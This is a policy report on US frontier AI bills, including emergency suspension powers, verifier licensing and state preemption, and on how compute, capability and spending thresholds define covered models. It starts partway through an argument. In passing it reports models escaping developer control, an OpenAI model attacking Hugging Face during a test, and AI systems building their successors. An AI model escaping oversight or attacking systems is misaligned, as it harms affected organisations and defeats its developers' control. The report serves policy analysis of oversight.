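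The practical disagreement is therefore about timing. A federal law with equivalent duties could replace the three state laws with little loss of safety and would spare developers some paperwork. A moratorium like the one the Senate rejected would remove the state duties first and leave Congress to agree on a replacement later. Until Congress did so, no American law written for frontier models would require developers to tell any government if they lost control of one.

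## The frontier AI bills before Congress

Several bills in Congress would require developers to tell the federal government when they lose control of a model, and some would let officials shut a model down. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19. The same day, three other House members outlined the SAFE AI Act, and on December 3 Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act.

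Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July bill is therefore the best guide to most of the revision's terms, though some may change. The main reported change concerns state law.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research institute, says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos persuaded her to act.

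*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the July text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations used in later fine-tuning and other substantial changes, as it does under California's SB 53.

The bill then sorts developers into three tiers, described in the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Each tier also has the duties of the tier above it in the table.

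| Tier | Test | Duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Trains a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each model; report incidents |
| Large | Also has $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish a safety framework, register, and have an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Also has $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed verification organization for ongoing assessment |

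The June draft defined a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The three state laws still use that threshold. The change matters most for well-funded companies with little revenue. A start-up with $60 million in sales that has spent $2 billion on AI in three years would be a large developer under the July bill but not under California's law. A start-up with no sales would stay in the lowest tier under both.

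The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a report on a model's capabilities, intended uses and risks "before or when" they deploy it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). They could redact trade secrets and security details. Developers could publish the report at the same time as they release the model, so officials would have no guaranteed time to react. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally.

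The penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that withheld a required report for 60 days could owe $60 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The U.S. Attorney General and any state attorney general who opts in to the system can enforce the penalty.

### Who would check the models

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the checking to private "independent verification organizations", which an Under Secretary would license and oversee. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, writes in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that these organizations would judge whether a very large developer's framework, if followed properly, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. He argues that this approach is more flexible than writing technical standards into law.

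Verifiers could go further than the audits in the White House Accord and Illinois's law, which mostly check whether a company follows its own rules. A verifier could also find that those rules are too weak.

The weak point is the verifier's independence. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the top tier at roughly five companies, so a verifier that loses one client might lose a fifth of its potential market. This would give it a strong incentive to keep its clients happy, and government oversight would have to be strict enough to outweigh that incentive.

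An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have given the job to the government. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed it in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to an Energy Department program for testing before putting them on the market. The threshold is the same 10^26 operations, and changing the definition would take a joint resolution of Congress. Officials therefore could not widen or quietly narrow the law's reach, but the definition could easily go out of date.

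Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would go further still with a framework that she has not introduced as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that it would require AI companies to have a federal charter. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities, and companies would need federal approval before release.

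### Who could shut a model down

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or limit the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending catastrophic risk. The Secretary and a developer could disagree about what counts as "impending". For example, if tests show that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the developer could argue that no disaster is impending as long as only its own staff can use the model.

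According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *HR9925*, provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days and final orders could last up to 90 days, with possible renewal. If that is accurate, the power would be better defined than the one Lutnick used against Anthropic in June. His letter relied on export law, had no end date and could restrict only foreign access. The bill would require a specific finding and reach models inside the company, which the June executive order does not.

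Charlie Bullock of LawAI writes that the FRONTIER Act's rulemaking and emergency powers are the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. Zvi quotes his comments in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock was comparing the act with a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which CNA describes in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

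To suspend a model under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington. The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

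Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement, because one official's letter made it lose its two best models for almost three weeks. The idea still has merit, since a judge can act within hours in a real emergency and the government would have to produce evidence, which Lutnick never did in public. The greater difficulty is the high standard of proof. Officials may have only a few test results and an alarming incident, and a court could reasonably find that these do not show a disaster is imminent.

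The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to be able to stop their systems and would have 15 days to report an incident. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Homeland Security could order a company to slow or turn off its system. Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day.

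Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack. It applies to systems offered to third parties, and the attack involved an unreleased model. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, proposed addressing the problem by adding containment language to that act.

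### State laws under a federal floor

The sponsors have substantially changed their position on state law in five months. The June draft would have overridden state rules for three years. The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. In November, Trahan changed the provision to a federal floor, which overrides weaker state laws and lets more protective ones stand.

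Under a federal floor, Illinois could keep its published yearly audits and New York its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, as long as they were stricter than the federal rules. It may be hard to tell which law is stricter if, for example, the federal deadline is 15 days and a state allows 30 but requires reports on many more kinds of incident. If courts compare the laws one provision at a time, the developer follows the federal deadline and the state's longer list. If they compare the laws as a whole, someone has to decide which protects people better.

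The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants one national rule. Its economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and most of the 131 enacted in 2025 do not concern frontier developers. It is therefore poor evidence about the cost of three laws that apply to a handful of companies.

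The floor also weakens the bargain between the two sponsors. Obernolte had looked for a Democrat who would accept an override of state laws, and Trahan's revision drops most of that override. Obernolte is not known to have endorsed the new version. If he withdraws, the bill loses its best-known Republican supporter, and other members could not easily replace his standing as the former chair of the House AI task force.

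### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, wrote the outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The sponsors promise mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, greater transparency and civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement gives no compute threshold, penalty amounts or starting dates, and Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

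Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If the final text keeps those words, the power could differ from the FRONTIER Act's. The government could act against smaller threats, because a serious danger may fall well short of a catastrophe. But it might have to wait longer to act, because "immediate" sounds stricter than "impending".

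Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work before their systems come into wide use. Her phrase could describe government or private testers, but the bill's title suggests a substantial role for the government. Jacobs says states could adopt stronger protections, and Maloy says Utah and other states could still add their own safeguards.

Schiff's MONITOR Act is the newest of the bills. His announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presents it as a major safety package for "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies. He argued that Congress should require every company to have them, since otherwise only willing companies would.

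### AI systems that build their successors

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Tracking would give officials some warning but would not slow that development.

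On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. His proposal would also require developers to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.

If the wait were 90 days from the end of training, a model finished on March 1 could not help build its successor until May 30. Researchers would have that time to look for hidden faults before the model could pass them on. The delay would slow a company that now builds a new model every four months much more than one that takes a year.

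The rule would be difficult to define. An engineer who asks the new model to fix an error in the next model's training code is doing a very ordinary kind of AI research with it. Banning such requests might stop most of the company's programmers from using their own product, but exempting them could allow a large amount of research done in small pieces. Inspectors would need to see how staff use the model, which may be why Amodei also proposed outside evaluators with "employee-like access".

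Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders consider a speed limit inadequate. Their bill would ban "superintelligent" AI altogether.

### One model under four proposals

Suppose a company has $900 million in yearly revenue and has spent $4 billion on AI over three years. It finishes training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in June 2027, uses it internally over the summer and plans to release it in October. At 40 percent utilization, the training run takes about 210 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which cost $420 million at $2 each.

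Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the company is a large developer but not a very large one. It must register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year, but it does not need a licensed verifier. In August its testers discover that the model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The company must report this even though nobody outside it has access to the model, and the Commerce Department could suspend internal use if it judged a catastrophe to be impending. If Commerce does nothing, the company can publish its report and release the model on the same day in October.

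The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the model that summer, because the company does not offer it to others. It probably wouldn't cover the model at release either, because it applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. If the model earned $100 million in 2027 and $600 million in 2028, coverage would begin in 2029, when the company might already have replaced it.

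The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would require the company to submit the model to the Energy Department before October. It is the only one of the four bills that makes government testing a condition of release.

Under Anthropic's draft, an independent evaluator that found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The company could keep using the model until a judge ordered it to stop.

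### Objections from industry and safety groups

Industry objects mainly to the cost. In Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, critics of the June draft attack its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. The sponsors answer that the duties increase with the developer's size, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) emphasizes. That answer is fair on cost, since a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford a verifier.

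A newcomer escapes the most expensive duty until it is very large, which also partly answers the worry that regulation protects incumbents. But once it reached the top tier, it would have to follow whatever the verifiers regarded as good practice, which they would have developed with about five established companies.

The objection about delay is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which requires no waiting period or approval before release. Safety groups instead complain that the bill does too little. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and organizations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than by companies. The bill only partly meets this request, since each developer still writes its own framework. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires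 Critical Changes* also criticizes the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

The government's lack of technical capacity may be the most serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a similar blueprint from OpenAI because its evaluations and audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. Licensing private verifiers reduces the number of testers the government must employ, but officials still need enough expertise to recognize a bad verifier. CAISI, with a small budget and no permanent director, would struggle to do that now. Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes", which helps with outdated rules but not with a shortage of staff.

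### The chances of passage

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Any bill that has not passed by then expires and must be reintroduced. Schiff introduced his bill a month before that deadline. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July. Neither committee is known to have voted on it. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends.

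In the Senate, opponents can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 members vote to end debate. If the president vetoes a bill, Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. The table assumes that everyone votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
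| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours who favors strict regulation, thinks 60 votes are probably within reach but expects a veto override to be very hard. Hawley's bill shows that some Republican senators want binding rules, and a few more would be enough to end debate. Finding eleven for an override would be harder, especially since many Republicans would have to vote openly against their own president.

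Trump would probably veto any bill that slows development, because he has dismissed calls for a slowdown as coming from "negative forces". He is less certain to veto a bill close to the Accord, whose signers wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. Supporters could also attach a measure to a bill the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defense bill. Wiblin suggests funding CAISI this way, and sees signs of broad support for mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

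Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI, which would take work away from their committees. Lieu is drafting his own testing and auditing bill, and he would reject federal rules that prevent states from going further. In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune has drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain. Given these numbers, a law on incident reporting or funding for government testers has a reasonable chance in 2027. A power to halt models or slow AI research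 probably needs either Trump's consent or an incident serious enough to change many Republican votes.

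## Which models each definition covers

The FRONTIER Act, the three state laws, President Biden's 2023 order and the 2025 export rule on model weights all start from a figure of 10^26 training operations. The other measures rely on test scores, product names, contracts or a company's signature. The table gives the terms each measure had while in force or, for the bill, the terms in its July 2026 text.

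| Measure | Which models | Who decides | What it requires | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 order's reporting rule | Over 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data) | Developer, by its own count | Reports on plans, security and test results | Yes, until January 2025 |
| NIST guidelines on misuse | Broad models with dangerous abilities | Developer | Assess and reduce the risk | No |
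| 2024 security memorandum | Near the best on public benchmarks | Federal officials | Nothing from developers; agencies seek voluntary tests | No; rescinded June 2026 |
| CAISI agreements | Unreleased models the developer shares | Developer and CAISI | Access for testing | No |
| 2025 export rule on weights | 10^26 or more, closed, and not behind the best open model | Developer, or BIS if asked | License to send weights abroad | Yes, but BIS never enforced it |
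| 2025 purchasing memorandum | Any language model an agency buys | The agency | Documents and a way to report biased answers | Through contracts |
| June 2026 letter | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary | License for foreign access | Yes, for 18 days |
| June 2026 order | Above a classified cyber score | NSA director | Up to 30 days' government access | No |
| The Accord | The signers' own models | Each signer | Controls, internal team, audit, board committee | No |
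| State laws | Over 10^26; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer; attorney general can sue | Reports on models and incidents, safety frameworks | Yes; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26, in three tiers by revenue and spending | Developer | Reports, frameworks, audits, outside verification | Not law |

### Six models and their training compute

Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations and xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10^26. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). Neither developer has published an exact total, so both estimates could be well off. But GPT-4's estimate would have to be five times too low, or Grok 3's more than four times too high, to move either model across the 10^26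 threshold.

It is unclear whether GPT-5 exceeds the threshold. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, its predecessor, but gives no total for either model. If GPT-4.5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, GPT-5 would be above the threshold at half that amount and below it at a quarter. Epoch AI adds that most leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under about 6 × 10^25 operations, which makes a total below the threshold plausible for GPT-5.

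Anthropic has not disclosed Claude Fable 5's training compute, and no outside estimate is known, so the best clue is the company's budget. Epoch AI estimates its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, just after the model's release. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million on Nvidia H100s at $2 an hour, so that budget could have paid for about 70 such runs. Fable 5 is therefore probably above the threshold. But the budget also pays for experiments and for serving customers, and a leading model can take less compute than an older one, as GPT-5 did.

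The compute of a Chinese open-weight model is easier to work out when its developer publishes the details. Moonshot AI did so for Kimi K2, the base of the Kimi K2 Thinking model that CAISI evaluated in late 2025. It has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, pre-training took:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24

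That is 3 percent of the threshold and about a seventh of the compute used to train GPT-4, although the model is much more capable than GPT-4. Post-training would have to use more than 30 times as much compute as pre-training for the model to cross the threshold. Newer Chinese models may be larger, but one with 50 billion active parameters would have to be trained on about 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than 20 times as many tokens as Kimi K2 was trained on.

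The sixth model is hypothetical. A start-up with $20 million in annual revenue trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 11 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^24 operations. A fifth of those operations use text written by another company's closed model, which itself took 4 × 10^26 operations to train. This is called distillation, and Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that a student model can be nearly as capable as its teacher while staying under a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act can still cover such a model through benchmarks and other indicators, as the law firm notes, but California's law has no such fallback.

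### Applying the definitions

The next table shows which definitions cover each model as its developer released it, regardless of dates. "Unknown" means that there isn't enough public information to tell.

| Model | Over 10^26 operations | Large developer under state law | 2025 weights rule | June 2026 letter | June 2026 cyber test | The Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | No | Yes | No | No | Unknown, probably not | Unclear |
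| Grok 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | Unclear |
| GPT-5 | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unclear |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown, probably yes | Yes | Unknown, probably yes | Yes | Unknown, probably yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No | No, on known facts | No | No | No, if the leaked terms are right | No |
| Start-up's model | No | No | Yes | No | Unknown | No |

The first column covers Biden's reporting rule, the states' definition of a frontier model and the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic count as large developers in the second column because each has enough revenue, on its own or through its owner, and has almost certainly trained at least one model above 10^26. The Accord column is unclear for older models because the signers promised to monitor their "models" without saying which.

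The compute test clearly classifies four of the six models, but not GPT-5 and Fable 5. A law based on compute can still work for those two because OpenAI and Anthropic know how much compute they used, but outsiders cannot check whether the companies have counted honestly.

Outsiders cannot use the cyber test to determine with certainty whether any one of the American models is covered. The review may also cover more models than the order's definition suggests. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

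Only the defunct weights rule would have covered the start-up's model. That rule added the teacher's 4 × 10^26 operations to the student's total, because more than a tenth of the training used the teacher's unpublished text. It would have been awkward to apply, since the start-up would have needed to know how much compute another company had used to train a secret model. It also restricted only exports, and the start-up could have avoided it by publishing the weights.

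*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by rank, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "frontier" than the other definitions here. GPT-4, Grok 3, GPT-5 and Fable 5 would all have qualified at release. Kimi K2 Thinking very probably would have too, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones. By December 2026, GPT-4, Grok 3 and GPT-5 would no longer qualify.

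### Is the count hard to dispute?

Heim and Koessler make the main case for using compute as the threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm it without learning how the model works. Training with more compute also generally costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies. The argument fits GPT-4 and Grok 3 well, because their developers could have told from the training plan alone whether each model would exceed 10^26 operations.

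Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that "training compute" is harder to define than it looks. Suppose a run crashes and the developer repeats part of it. The finished model took 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and the lost work took another 10^25. The total of 1.05 × 10^26 exceeds SB 53's threshold of 10^26 only if the lost work counts, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether it does. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask about failed experiments and about models that keep learning after release. If every operation of such a model counted as training, it might cross the threshold just because many people used it.

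Heim and Koessler argue that such details seldom matter for long, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, a disputed 10 percent of the total equals about 25 days of growth, and the developer's next model will be well above the threshold.

That answer works for crashed runs but not for distillation. The start-up's model used 2 × 10^24 operations if the teacher is left out and about 4 × 10^26 if it is included, which is 200 times as many. Which figure is right depends on whether the law should treat knowledge taken from another model as training, and more careful measurement can't settle that.

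### Compute and capability

A threshold of 10^26 is useful only if models above it tend to be more dangerous than models below it. Hooker doubted this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and fixed thresholds "shortsighted", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler thought her essay lacked nuance. They agreed that better algorithms would weaken the link between compute and risk, but expected this to happen gradually.

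GPT-5 is a sign that a compute threshold can become outdated quickly. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI, developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI's rough estimate, based on limited data, is that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million and $2 million. A threshold set between those two totals would cover the older model but not the newer one, although they perform equally well.

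The same change weakens one of Heim and Koessler's recommendations. They wanted thresholds to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent more, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry observers who put post-training at 10 to 20 percent of total training compute in 2025. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could expand post-training tenfold every four months, though not for much more than a year. The three states count both stages, which now looks like the better choice.

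More compute also does not guarantee a better model. Grok 4 had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that observers did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model work longer on each question. OpenAI's o1 made this method prominent in late 2024, soon after California's legislature had passed a bill with a threshold meant for the larger successors of GPT-4. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for the trade, counted in powers of ten:

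effective compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × extra run-time compute

A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual run-time compute has an effective exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it should perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations, well above the 10^26 threshold. By the same rule, GPT-4 would need about 10 times its usual run-time compute to match a model trained with 10^26 operations, and Kimi K2 would need about 150 times.

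These figures are imprecise because the studies Ord cites support any factor from 0.5 to 1, which puts the multiple for Kimi K2 between about 30 and 1,100. Many techniques also stop helping after a certain point, as Ord says, and a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the compute. Extra thinking helps most where the model can check its own answer, as in mathematics and programming. This is a concern for cybersecurity, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

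None of the thresholds that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys imposes a duty based on run-time compute. Adding run-time compute to the total would cause a different problem, because the same model would be above the threshold for a customer who pays for long answers and below it for one who doesn't. Ord considers a second, lower threshold, for instance 10^24 operations, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long thinking. It would cover Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5 and probably the start-up's model, but also many other models.

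Caputo writes in a 2025 draft that when progress came from ever larger pre-training runs, a government could find the important developers by tracking their data centers and could roughly predict how good the next model would be. It can still find developers this way to some extent, but its predictions have become much less reliable.

### How many models will pass 10^26?

Epoch AI's May 2025 projection counts notable models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, costly to train or otherwise important:

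| Models above 10^26 operations | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses a different method and forecasts between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. This is fairly consistent with Epoch AI's figures, since steady growth between its medians would give about 120 by then. Both are more likely to be too low than too high. Epoch AI leaves out obscure models and counts all versions built on one pre-training run as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. A law that treats each version as a new model would cover more models.

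A regulator that receives reports on 200 models has to find the few that matter. Epoch AI concludes that the regulator would have to either handle the large number of models or raise the threshold over time. The state laws limit this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for large developers.

Raising the threshold would exclude more strong models. A threshold of 10^27 would leave out both Grok 3 and Grok 4, and developers could use ten times as much compute to build a strong model without being covered. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, as Heim and Koessler point out, while the growing number of harmless models is a reason to raise it. California's Department of Technology will face both arguments in its yearly review and cannot satisfy both with a single number.

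### Testing for the danger itself

A capability test avoids these problems because it measures what the government is worried about. If the start-up's model were unusually good at breaking into networks, the NSA's test could reveal it, but a 10^26 threshold would not. A test could also clear a very large model that turned out to be harmless.

But the score depends on how the testers run the test. A model that succeeds at an attack in 5 percent of attempts will probably fail if testers allow one attempt, but it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once if they allow 50 independent attempts. A real attacker can often try 50 times, so allowing 50 attempts is more realistic for many attacks, but it also costs 50 times as much. Safeguards also affect the score. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but they could score very differently if the NSA tested each one as a customer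 would use it. The order sets no rule for the number of attempts or the use of safeguards, and the benchmarking process is classified.

Capability tests also come late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) grants that regulating by capability would be more direct but says that people often discover what a system can do only after training or even after release. By then the developer may have used the model internally for months.

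Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a company has a reason not to run a test if a bad result would bring it under regulation. Skipping tests would be especially harmful now, because governments still learn most of what they know about dangerous capabilities from the developers.

Some of the secrecy is avoidable. Michelle De Mooy, a consultant writing in Tech Policy Press, compares frontier models with encryption products. For decades, the government published the key length at which a product needed export review but kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because anyone can look up a product's key length, while a model's hacking score has to be found by experiment.

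Heim and Koessler would combine the two approaches, using compute to select which models deserve a closer look and tests to determine what the developer must do about them. This is sensible for large models, and it is roughly what Biden's order began to do. But Kimi K2 Thinking and the start-up's model would fall below the compute threshold and never be tested.

### Rules for the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the company rather than the model. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

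This test settles cases that the compute test could not. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024 and was on course to spend $9 billion in 2025. The rule would therefore have covered OpenAI regardless of how much compute GPT-5 used. Anthropic's budget is also far above $1 billion. xAI very likely qualifies, since Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 alone cost around $500 million. The start-up does not qualify, and Moonshot's spending is not public.

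A rule on companies can also cover conduct that has little to do with any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that poorly secures a powerful training method and loses it to a foreign government. Another developer might have two models, one highly autonomous and one with knowledge of biological weapons, that are safe separately but dangerous when allowed to work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where a firm's careless decision can suddenly make a sound product risky. They contrast both with medicines, which seldom change after they leave the factory.

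Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach also removes the need to define what counts as a new model. Under a model-based rule, someone has to decide whether an upgrade is large enough to require a new report. Under their proposal, covered companies would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they have found, and again before any decision likely to produce a large gain in capabilities.

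The obvious way to evade such a rule is to split the spending among several companies. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic in banking and labor law, and SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue toward a developer's total. Because so few companies are involved, an attempt would be easy to spot.

California's law is a hybrid of compute and revenue thresholds, and a company's revenue matters only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe such designs as a reasonable intermediate step. The hybrid works fairly well in the test cases. OpenAI must follow its published safety framework even if GPT-5 is below the compute threshold. Only the separate report on each new frontier model depends on the compute used to train that model.

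If dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, a start-up's model could help someone build a biological weapon even if it is well behind the frontier, and a rule for billion-dollar developers would not cover that start-up. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this problem. In their view, strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail anyway without international cooperation.

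Foreign releases raise the same difficulty sooner. Moonshot has no duties under the American measures compared here, and anyone in the United States can download its models' weights. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, as Epoch AI estimates, a rule for American developers controls a new capability for about four months before something similar is free to download. CAISI estimated an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4, which would allow a little more time. Compute thresholds would also miss Moonshot's Kimi K2, because its training compute is far below 10^26 operations. The June 2026 order could in principle cover a foreign open model, but officials reportedly chose to exempt open models from the review.

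For that situation, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, probably with the help of frontier models. The cybersecurity provisions of the June 2026 order do a little of this. These defenses would help against an attack by any model, including one that no definition covers.
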